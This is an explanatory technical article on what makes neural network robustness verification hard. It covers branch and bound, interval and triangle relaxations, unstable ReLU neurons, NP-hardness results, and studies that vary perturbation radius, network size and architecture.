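# What makes neural network verification problems hard, and how searching over the perturbation radius controls their difficulty

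## What a neural network verifier decides and how it searches

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, or to find an input that violates it. Testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs, whereas a verifier must account for the whole set, which is usually infinite. Demand for such proofs comes mainly from safety-critical systems. An early example was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks from the prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

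A verifier's unit of work is an instance, which consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of instances for comparing verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of the competition that has compared verifiers on common benchmarks every year since 2020.

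### The robustness question

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to the results. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and outputs that sum unchanged. When the sum is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. Both behaviours are linear, and the only source of difficulty is the switch between them. If every neuron's state were fixed, the whole network would be a single linear function. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

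Take an input x₀ whose correct class is y, and write f_k(x) for the score of class k at the point x. The margin at x is

μ(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum over all classes k other than y.

A positive margin means that the network still answers y. The permitted inputs are those that differ from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, where ε is the perturbation radius. They form the ball B(x₀, ε) in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. Geometrically this "ball" is a box: in an image, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. The local robustness question is whether

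min μ(x) > 0 over all x in B(x₀, ε).

If the inequality holds, the instance is robust. If the margin is zero or negative at any point in the ball, the instance is non-robust, and that point is a counterexample.

Many tools and file formats write UNSAT for robust and SAT for non-robust because they encode the counterexample. They list the constraints a counterexample must satisfy (it lies in the ball, it obeys the network's equations, and its margin is not positive), and the verifier checks whether anything satisfies them all.

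Other properties reduce to the same form as robustness. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to append a few layers to a network so that a single output is positive exactly when the property holds. This works for any property made of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or". The verifier then needs only the sign of that output's minimum, not its exact value, and much of the speed of modern verifiers comes from stopping as soon as the sign is certain.

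### Counterexamples, proofs and running out of time

A single counterexample is enough to justify the answer "non-robust", and anyone can check it by running the network once. To answer "robust", the verifier needs an argument that covers the whole ball. Bunel and colleagues stress that it must prove no counterexample can exist, since failing to find one is not enough.

An attack is a fast search for a counterexample. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in the ball, repeatedly moves in a direction that lowers the margin, and returns to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. Finding a counterexample proves the instance non-robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove it robust, because the descent may have stopped at a local minimum while a counterexample lies elsewhere. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably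 Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly. Robust instances are harder because they have no counterexample that could end the search.

A complete verifier can in principle decide every instance, while an incomplete verifier can prove some robust instances but must leave the rest undecided. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal incomplete verifier entered in VNN-COMP 2026, runs PGD, then computes fast bounds on the margin, and returns "unknown" if neither step gives an answer.

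A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide an instance only if it has unlimited time, but each instance has a time limit. If the verifier reaches that limit, it reports a timeout and the instance remains undecided. The instance may be robust, with a proof too long to finish in the allotted time, or non-robust, with a counterexample that nobody has found.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Most complete verifiers for ReLU networks use some form of branch and bound, a general method for minimizing a difficult function. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers with different origins, including Reluplex, are special cases of it. The verifier starts with the full ball and proceeds as follows.

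1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current set of inputs. The exact minimum is too expensive, so the verifier replaces the behaviour of each neuron with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set over which minimising is cheap. The result can lie below the true minimum but never above it.
2. If the lower bound is positive, discard the set. It contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise test for a counterexample, with an attack or by running the network at a promising point. If the real margin there is zero or negative, stop and answer "non-robust".
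4. If the test finds nothing, split the set into two parts and return to step 1 with each. Once every part has been discarded, the answer is "robust".

Verifiers commonly split a problem in one of two ways. They can cut the box in half along one input coordinate, or they can pick a neuron whose state the bounds don't determine and treat its two states as separate cases. The neuron's input is constrained to be at least 0 in one case and at most 0 in the other. The neuron is linear within each case, so it needs no relaxation and adds no relaxation error (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

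A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

The output is −a − b, and the property is that the output stays above −5, so the margin is 5 − a − b. One of the two neurons is always 0, so a + b equals the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, which is at most 4. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1, and the property holds.

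Suppose the verifier starts with interval bounds, the relaxation that needs the least computation, which give each neuron a lowest and a highest value. Each of the two sums lies between −4 and 4, so each neuron lies between 0 and 4, and the lower bound on the margin is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. This bound is too low to prove that the margin is positive, because the calculation allows a and b to reach 4 together, which no input can make them do. An attack also fails, because no counterexample exists.

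Splitting on neuron a finishes the proof in one step, provided that the verifier uses the new constraint when it bounds b. Where x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, b is 0 and a is at most 4, so the margin is at least 1. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so the margin is again at least 1. Splitting on the inputs instead takes three steps. Halving the range of x₁ raises the interval bound only to −1 on each half. Halving the range of x₂ in each half then gives four boxes, each with a bound of 1.

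The choice of split matters far more in a network with thousands of neurons and input coordinates. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to choose which neuron to split. On various convolutional networks, this roughly halved the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule of the time. Solving time therefore depends on both the instance and the verifier. Lu and Kumar also describe neuron splits as more effective for large networks. Input splits work well when there are few input coordinates, as in ACAS Xu, which has five.

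### Four kinds of proof

Branch and bound describes how a verifier searches. Verifiers also differ in the evidence they ultimately produce that an instance is robust, and Troxell and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

A single-pass relaxation computes one lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, without splitting. It is fast, but whether it succeeds depends entirely on how tight the relaxation is. SuperSimple uses it after its initial attack. A partition search runs the branch-and-bound loop to produce a set of pieces that cover the ball, with a positive lower bound on the margin for each piece as evidence. α,β-CROWN is a current tool that does this, computing the bounds for many pieces in parallel on GPUs.

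SAT-style refutation uses techniques from programs that solve logical formulas. NeuralSAT treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable and tries to show that no combination of states is compatible with a counterexample. When a partial combination leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict as a new logical clause, which rules out other combinations that would fail for the same reason. Reachability methods work forwards from the input. NNV, for example, passes a geometric description of the whole ball through the network layer by layer to get a set that encloses every possible output, then checks that this set contains no wrong answer.

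Real tools combine these kinds of proof. α,β-CROWN computes a relaxation inside every piece of its partition, and the reachability tool nnenum also splits its domain. The distinction matters for the amount of computation because each kind of proof grows with a different quantity. A partition grows with the number of pieces, a refutation with the number of partial combinations to rule out, and a reachable set with the complexity of its description.

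### The worst case and the single instance

In theory, the problem is as hard as the classic hard problems of logic. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time on every instance, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

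The core of the argument is a translation from 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of clauses true together, where each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) by "or". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the literals of one clause, each 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron can compute

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This is 1 when at least one literal is true and 0 when none is. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof, including its handling of real-valued inputs, which need not be exactly 0 or 1. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. NP-completeness applies to the search for a counterexample; proving that none exists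 is the complementary problem and is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes.

Later work shows that verification can remain hard even when a network has few inputs or its weights are not finely tuned. A brute-force verifier can enumerate every region on which the network is linear. For a network with ℓ layers, n hidden neurons and d inputs, this method's running time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) constructed networks that stay hard to verify after random noise has shifted every weight, again under a standard assumption.

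These hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs construct networks whose weights encode logical formulas. They don't establish how hard it is to verify a particular trained network around a particular input. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard to verify. Katz and colleagues had already proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron states, far more than any computer could list. They could do this because many of the neurons never needed a split during the search.

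Such a large number can be misleading, because the verifier only has to split neurons whose state the bounds leave unsettled. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. A neuron whose state is settled over the whole ball is linear there, so it never needs splitting. If k neurons remain unsettled, splitting them creates at most 2ᵏ final cases, and a good bound discards many of these early. When ε is so small that k is zero, the network is linear on the ball, and one pass gives the exact minimum of the margin. With a larger ε, hundreds of neurons can remain unsettled for the same network and input.

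## Unstable neurons and loose bounds

The number of unsettled neurons grows with ε for a geometric reason, which is easiest to see in the first hidden layer. A neuron there computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b a constant. Write z₀ for its value at the centre of the ball. A change of up to ε in coordinate i moves the sum by at most ε|wᵢ|, and the coordinates move independently. Over the whole ball, the neuron's input therefore takes every value from

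z₀ − ε‖w‖₁ to z₀ + ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. As long as ε‖w‖₁ is smaller than |z₀|, this range lies on one side of zero and the neuron is stable: it keeps the state that it has at the centre. Once ε exceeds |z₀|/‖w‖₁, the range crosses zero and the neuron is unstable. A larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre, so raising ε can make stable neurons unstable but never the reverse.

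The range widens quickly when a neuron has many inputs. Suppose a neuron is connected to all 784 pixels of an image of a digit and its weights have an average size of 0.05. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 39, and changing each pixel by only 0.01 can move the neuron's input by 0.39.

Deeper layers have no such simple formula. According to *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023), deciding whether a given neuron is stable is NP-hard, because a ReLU can be appended to a network's output, and deciding whether that last neuron ever changes state is then the verification problem itself. In practice, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input and treats the neuron as unstable whenever l < 0 < u. The number of neurons it treats as unstable therefore depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the network. In a small example in *Harnessing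 Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a first pass places one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9. A slower calculation raises the lower bound to 0, so the verifier no longer needs to split that neuron.

An unstable neuron makes verification harder in two ways. The verifier may have to split it, so k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, and until it is split, its relaxation loosens the bound on the margin. Some verifiers instead translate the instance into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. They need one such variable per unstable neuron, so the number of unstable neurons governs their search too. The network's total size matters less. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network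 with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

A verifier computes interval bounds layer by layer. To find a neuron's lowest possible input, it takes the lowest value of every earlier neuron with a positive weight and the highest value of every earlier neuron with a negative weight. To find the highest possible input, it does the opposite. The ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with 0.

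Interval bounds treat neurons as if they could vary independently, as in the toy network of Bunel and colleagues. This loses information even when no neuron is unstable. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an input t lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute t + 2 and −t + 2. Both neurons are always active, and their sum is always 4. Interval bounds place the first between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so they place the sum between 3 and 5.

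Such errors grow with depth. The width of a neuron's input interval is the sum of the previous layer's interval widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to more than 1, the intervals can widen at every layer, even where the true ranges stay narrow because positive and negative contributions cancel. A wider interval is more likely to cross zero, so the verifier counts more neurons in the next layer as unstable, and each needs its own relaxation. In the third layer of their networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval bounds overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%. An improved version, which cancels shared terms where neurons are provably active, kept the error below 36.8% in that layer and below 0.4% in the first two.

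The triangle relaxation keeps more information. Let z be the input of an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, and let a be its output. The exact graph of the ReLU is a bent line, and the relaxation replaces it with the smallest convex region that contains this line:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Terms from different neurons can still cancel, because the upper edge is a function of z and z is linear in earlier values. For a stable neuron, the relaxation is exact.

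The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation permits values up to −lu/(u − l). For a neuron in the first layer, write r for ε‖w‖₁. The largest error is then

(r² − z₀²)/(2r), once r exceeds |z₀|.

The error starts at zero and approaches r/2 as the radius grows. A neuron that has just become unstable therefore adds almost no error, while one whose range extends far on both sides of zero adds a lot.

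A relaxation can only lower the bound, so a proof that uses it also holds for the real network. *MUC-G4* (2025) relies on this to avoid the exponential number of cases, but it loses completeness because a counterexample to the relaxed problem may not correspond to any real input. The method therefore relaxes only some neurons and tries to identify those that the relaxation would overestimate most.

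### A network with two neurons

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of these effects. Let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.3, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1,

margin = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.1,

with the centre at (0, 0), where the margin is 0.3. Both neurons have ‖w‖₁ = 2, so their inputs range over 0.3 ± 2ε and 0.1 ± 2ε. The second neuron becomes unstable when ε exceeds 0.05 and the first when ε exceeds 0.15.

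| ε | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Interval bound | Triangle bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.56 | −0.16 to 0.36 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.70 | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.21 | −0.10 |

At ε = 0.04 both neurons are active throughout the ball. The interval bound combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, which gives 0.22 − 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.14. This is positive, so the instance is robust and no search is needed. The true minimum is higher, at 0.22, because x₁ cancels when both neurons are active and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ + 0.3.

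At ε = 0.10 the second neuron is unstable, and the interval bound falls to 0.10 − 0.30 + 0.1 = −0.10. The instance is still robust, but intervals can't prove it. One split on z₂ does:

- If z₂ ≥ 0, both neurons are active and the margin is again 2x₂ + 0.3, which is at least 0.10.
- If z₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin is z₁ + 0.1, which is at least 0.20.

The first case works only if the verifier cancels x₁ after the split. If it goes back to separate intervals, it gets −0.10 again, so the split doesn't improve the bound on that side.

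The triangle relaxation proves this instance without a split. With l = −0.10 and u = 0.30, the upper edge gives ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.75(z₂ + 0.1). Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25, whose minimum on the ball is 0.05. At ε = 0.13 the same calculation gives −0.04, so the proof fails even though the true minimum margin is 0.04. The split still works at this radius, giving lower bounds of 0.04 and 0.14 in its two cases.

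At ε = 0.20 the point (0, −0.2) lies in the ball. It gives z₁ = 0.1 and z₂ = 0.3, so the margin is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the instance is non-robust.

The two cases of the split give the critical radius. For ε up to 0.15, the first neuron never becomes inactive. Where z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is at least 0.3 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.15. Where z₂ ≤ 0, the margin is at least 0.4 − 2ε, which is still positive at that radius. The point (0, −0.15) has a margin of exactly zero, so the critical radius is 0.15.

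Each method stops proving robustness at a different radius. The interval bound equals 0.3 − 4ε up to the critical radius and is positive only below 0.075. Once the second neuron is unstable, the triangle bound equals 0.35 − 3ε and stays positive up to about 0.117. From there to 0.15, the instance is robust, but neither relaxation can prove it without a split. Between 0.05 and 0.075, the second neuron is already unstable, but even the interval bound proves robustness. A verifier therefore needs to split an unstable neuron only when the bound is too loose for the remaining margin.

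### Neurons that depend on each other

The interval bound at ε = 0.10 fails because it combines the lowest output of one neuron with the highest output of the other, and no single input produces both. Troxell and colleagues built a family of networks around this weakness and called it MEAP, for mutually exclusive activation patterns. The hidden neurons come in pairs with opposite weights. For an input x, the two neurons of a pair receive

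p = γ + w·(x − x₀) and q = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where γ is a positive constant. The score of the pair is the larger of ReLU(p) and ReLU(q). The score of the correct class is the lowest score of any pair, and every other class scores 0.

To prove robustness, note that p + q = 2γ at every input, so the larger of p and q is at least γ. Every pair therefore scores at least γ, and so does the correct class, so the margin is at least γ everywhere. (If the pairs have different constants, the smallest one applies.) Such an instance is robust at any radius and has no critical radius.

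It can still be hard to verify. Over the ball, p and q both range over γ ± ε‖w‖₁. Both neurons are unstable when

0 < γ < ε‖w‖₁.

A relaxation that bounds the two neurons separately must then allow ReLU(p) and ReLU(q) to be 0 together. This would give the pair a score of 0 and the network a margin of 0, which is too low for a proof. Only the equation p + q = 2γ rules out that state in the real network, and separate bounds don't include that equation. The network also needs more ReLUs to compute the maxima and minima, for example max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so the error passes through more relaxed neurons before reaching the output.

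Troxell and colleagues generated 14 MEAP instances with 100 inputs and between 2 and 128 unstable pairs, and gave each of five verifiers 600 seconds per instance. The difficulty of these instances depended on the verifier. PyRAT, a reachability tool, solved all 14 in 21 seconds on average, and α,β-CROWN solved 13, but NeuralSAT solved only 6 and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, only 2. The fifth verifier, nnenum, solved none because it doesn't support the operations in these networks, so its result isn't evidence that the instances are hard.

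The same loss occurs in convolutional networks, where one filter scans the whole image. Troxell and colleagues paired channels that share a filter but add different constants, b > c. Both channels have the same filter response s, so ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) can't be negative. Bounding the two terms separately can still give a negative lower bound. Each of the five verifiers solved between 31 and 36 of these 46 instances.

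MEAP shows that unstable neurons can make an instance hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from their number. As the instances grow, the fraction of unstable neurons, the looseness of the interval bounds and the number of input directions that affect the margin all rise together. These are three of the five quantities in the difficulty profile that Troxell and colleagues propose. To isolate the effect of instability, an experiment has to change the number of unstable neurons while keeping the network's function, the input and ε the same.

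### Adding instability without changing the function

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, did this with a tool called ReluSplitter. It takes a stable neuron with input z between l and u, and picks an offset τ inside that range. Two new neurons then replace the old one, and a third in an added layer merges their outputs. In the simplest version they compute

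n₁ = ReLU(z − τ), n₂ = ReLU(τ − z), merged output = ReLU(n₁ − n₂ + τ).

If z is at least τ, then n₁ = z − τ and n₂ = 0. If z is below τ, then n₁ = 0 and n₂ = τ − z. In both cases the merging neuron receives z and outputs ReLU(z), so the network's function doesn't change. Both new neurons are unstable, however, because τ lies strictly inside the range of z. The general version also multiplies their inputs by scale factors of opposite sign, which the merging neuron divides out.

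In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1 lies between 3 and 7 and τ is 4.5. The inputs to the two new neurons then range from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5. Splitting this one neuron raises the number of unstable neurons in the small network from 2 to 4, and the number of possible combinations of active and inactive states from 4 to 16.

After the split, interval bounds on the merging neuron's input still run from 3 to 7, but the triangle relaxation, which was exact for this neuron in the original network, becomes looser. When z is 4.5, it allows the merged output to be anything within about 0.94 of the true value. The new neurons form an opposed pair like those in MEAP, and relaxing them separately again leaves out the equation that connects them.

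The extra neurons and the extra layer could slow a verifier down by themselves, so Li and Nguyen also built a control version of every instance, with the same size and layout but with parameters that leave the new neurons stable. They took instances from four competition benchmarks and kept only those that the verifiers had solved within a time limit of 60 or 120 seconds. They split the stably active neurons of the first ReLU layer in fully connected networks, and all of that layer's filters in convolutional networks. The verifiers had three times that time limit for the modified instances, and each result is the median of five runs.

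The table gives the net slowdown, which is the extra time the split version took divided by the original time, minus the same ratio for the control. A value of 1 means that instability added as much time as the original instance took.

| Benchmark (instances) | Verifier | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| | Marabou | 1.59 | 0.32 | 55.40 |
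| | NeuralSAT | 0.72 | 0.09 | 5.62 |
| | nnenum | 0.31 | 0.04 | 3.74 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 11.54 | 0.02 | 148.69 |
| | Marabou | 5.82 | 0.73 | 19.26 |
| | NeuralSAT | 5.28 | 0.25 | 65.04 |
| | nnenum | 5.91 | 3.01 | 52.93 |
| Oval21, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.86 | 0.79 | 24.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 8.72 | 1.49 | 44.45 |
| SRI ResNet (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.17 | 0.00 | 185.25 |
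| | NeuralSAT | 3.87 | 0.68 | 78.37 |

Every mean slowdown is positive, but most medians are small. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST, the typical instance barely slowed down, while a few took more than 100 times as long. Li and Nguyen attribute the low medians to fixed overhead. Many of the original instances were so easy that most of the running time went to loading libraries and reading files, which additional unstable neurons barely affect. Instances that were harder to begin with slowed down more.

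Splitting made some easy instances unsolvable within the time limit. Every verifier had solved all 41 original instances on the fully connected MNIST networks, but Marabou timed out on 13 of the split versions, α,β-CROWN on 3, nnenum on 1 and NeuralSAT on none. Li and Nguyen reran 55 split instances from the other two image benchmarks that had timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only 7 were solved within a new limit of 20 minutes. The table understates the largest slowdowns because the full running times of the timed-out runs are unknown.

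This is the most direct evidence that instability itself slows verification, because each comparison holds the function, the property and the correct answer fixed. But the control isn't always neutral. On SRI ResNet, α,β-CROWN timed out on some control versions although it solved both the original and the split version quickly, and on MNIST, Marabou solved the controls faster than the originals. In those rows, subtracting the control doesn't cleanly remove the effect of network size. The experiment also can't separate the effect of looser bounds from that of more splits, since the new neurons cause both. It provides little evidence about instances that were hard from the start, because Li and Nguyen had filtered those out. ReluSplitter handles only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs, and its opposed pairs may not resemble the unstable neurons that ordinary training produces.

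The verification competition has since adopted the method. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists a ReluSplitter benchmark in the extended track. The benchmark is built from instances used in earlier years, and the split versions have triple the time limit.

### Training networks to be stable

Seven years before ReluSplitter, Xiao and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction. They trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons, so that verification would be faster. During training they computed interval bounds l and u for every neuron and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

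−tanh(1 + u·l).

For a stable neuron, l and u have the same sign, so their product is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. For a badly unstable neuron, the product is strongly negative and the penalty approaches 1. Like certified training, the method uses bounds during training, but it targets the neurons' states rather than the margin.

To measure the effect, they trained MNIST networks identically except for the weight of the penalty, and verified them with a MILP-based tool at ε = 0.1. A network trained with a large weight had only 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without the penalty, and the tool solved its instances 65 times faster, but its ordinary accuracy was 1 percentage point lower. With weights that lowered accuracy by less than half a point, the speedup was between 4 and 13 times, depending on ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the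 speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times.

These speedups leave out the time the tool needs to set up each problem. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the average solving time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, but setup took another 4 to 10 seconds with either network, so the whole run became much less than 13 times faster. The gain matters more when solving is slow. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the share of test images that the tool could prove robust within 120 seconds rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy dropped from 50.69% to 40.45%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for such images may need more unstable neurons.

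They also found that changing the weights alone had a large effect. After standard training against attacks, the tool could prove robustness for only 19% of the MNIST images it tried, even with an hour for each. After they pushed the weights towards zero and removed the smallest, it could do so for 89.13%, with 120 seconds for each. They attribute the improvement to fewer variables in the solver's equations. Smaller weights may also help by narrowing every first-layer range, z₀ ± ε‖w‖₁.

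*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) revises the penalty. It measures each unstable neuron's distance from stability as the smaller of −l and u, and penalises the average. The earlier tanh penalty is nearly flat for a badly unstable neuron, so it does little to change that neuron during training. The newer penalty has a constant slope with respect to whichever bound is closer to zero.

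All such training changes the network, so the verifier proves something about a different network from the original. A user who already has a trained network needs a method that doesn't change its function. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* uses fast bounds to find the neurons that are already stable and removes them before the search begins. Duong and colleagues look for stable neurons during the search. Each split restricts the set of inputs, and other neurons may become stable on the smaller set, so the verifier doesn't have to split them. Their tool, VeriStable, solved 12 times as many problems as the version of NeuralSAT it extends, though that figure also includes gains from parallel search and from restarting the search when it gets stuck.

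## Network size, input dimension, architecture and training

A larger network usually takes longer to verify. More of its neurons can be unstable, so the search may need more cases, and each case takes longer because the verifier has to compute bounds through more neurons. Bunel and colleagues measured the time per case on two robust MNIST networks with the same convolutional layout. They bounded each case by solving a linear program, which minimises the margin subject to the relaxation's inequalities. One linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, with 1,226 ReLUs, and more than 2 seconds on the larger, with 4,804.

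Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN depend less on linear programs, and the 2026 competition included VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

However, size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The 45 ACAS Xu networks all have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, yet according to Ladner and colleagues the original verification times for their properties ranged from seconds to days. The team that proposed the vision transformers in the same competition kept them shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because transformers are hard to verify. Some instances for the much larger VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change.

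### Changing one property at a time

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran an early controlled study of these effects in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. As inputs they used the leading principal components of the images (the combinations of pixels that vary most across the data set), which let them choose the number of inputs freely. The property to verify was that the score for "odd" never exceeds the score for "even" by more than a chosen constant. This constant, rather than a perturbation radius, sets the margin by which the property holds or fails. Starting from one base problem, they changed one value at a time and obtained 27 problems.

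| What changed | Base value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 10 | 5, 25, 100, 500, 784 |
| Number of layers | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| Neurons per layer | 25 | 10, 15, 50, 100 |
| Amount by which the property holds | 1,000 | from −10,000 (fails) to 10,000 |

Bunel and colleagues gave each verifier two hours per problem on a single processor core. The verifiers included Reluplex, a MILP solver, several branch-and-bound methods, and Planet, which also searches over neuron states. Problems with more inputs were harder. Wider networks took longer, which they attribute to the larger number of ReLUs. They describe no trend for depth. Properties that held or failed by a large amount were easy, while those that barely held or barely failed were much harder. Solving times followed similar trends for all the verifiers, which suggested to Bunel and colleagues that some problems are intrinsically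 hard, not just hard for one method.

This conclusion rests on little data. No verifier solved more than half of the problems, and the journal version warns against generalising from only 27 networks. It also limits the claim to "almost all" methods, because the MILP solver's times were inconsistent. The networks also differed in more than the value under study. Test accuracy was 87.3% with 5 inputs and 98.69% with 25, so these networks had learned noticeably different functions.

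Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) later covered more factors in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*. They collected nine candidates from the literature and their own conjectures, and looked for a case in which each one made a difference. In the table, a verifier "decides" an instance when it gives a definite answer, robust or non-robust.

| Factor | Variation | Verifier | Observed effect |
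|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 16, 64 or 256, in 4 layers | Planet | Time can rise with more neurons |
| Number of layers | 1, 2 or 4, with 256 neurons in total | Planet | Time can rise with more layers |
| Layer type | Fully connected or convolutional | ERAN (DeepPoly) | Number decided varies |
| Activation function | ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | ERAN (DeepPoly) | Number decided varies |
| Input dimension | 1/16, 1/4 or all of the original | BaB | Number decided can rise with more inputs |
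| Range of each input | 1/4 to 4 times the original | ERAN (DeepZono) | Number decided can fall with a wider range |
| Perturbation radius | 0.01 to 0.1 | Reluplex | Time can rise with a larger radius |
| Centre of the ball | 10 different inputs | Neurify | Number decided varies |
| Learned weights | 10 trainings of one network | Planet | Number decided varies |

BaB, one of the branch-and-bound methods from the earlier study, splits inputs. ERAN and Neurify are bound-based verifiers, and ERAN can compute its bounds with different relaxations, including DeepPoly and DeepZono.

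The experiment on layers separates depth from size by keeping the total at 256 neurons. The largest possible number of neuron splits therefore stayed the same, but Planet could still take longer on the deeper networks. A likely cause is that relaxation errors in one layer widen the bounds in the next. Consistent with this, Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing every neuron's bounds on a smaller set of inputs improved the final bound more for a deep ACAS Xu network than for a shallow one.

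Xu and colleagues looked for only one case per factor, so their study shows that each factor can matter, but not how much or for which verifiers. Some factors affected only some verifiers. Input dimension affected how many instances BaB decided but not how many Reluplex did, and the radius affected Reluplex's time but not Neurify's.

### Input dimension

BaB decided more instances when the input had more dimensions, the opposite of the trend in the earlier study. Each input size needs its own trained network, so the weights changed along with the dimension and may explain the difference. The two studies therefore don't establish whether more input dimensions make verification easier or harder overall, although one search method clearly needs more computation as inputs are added.

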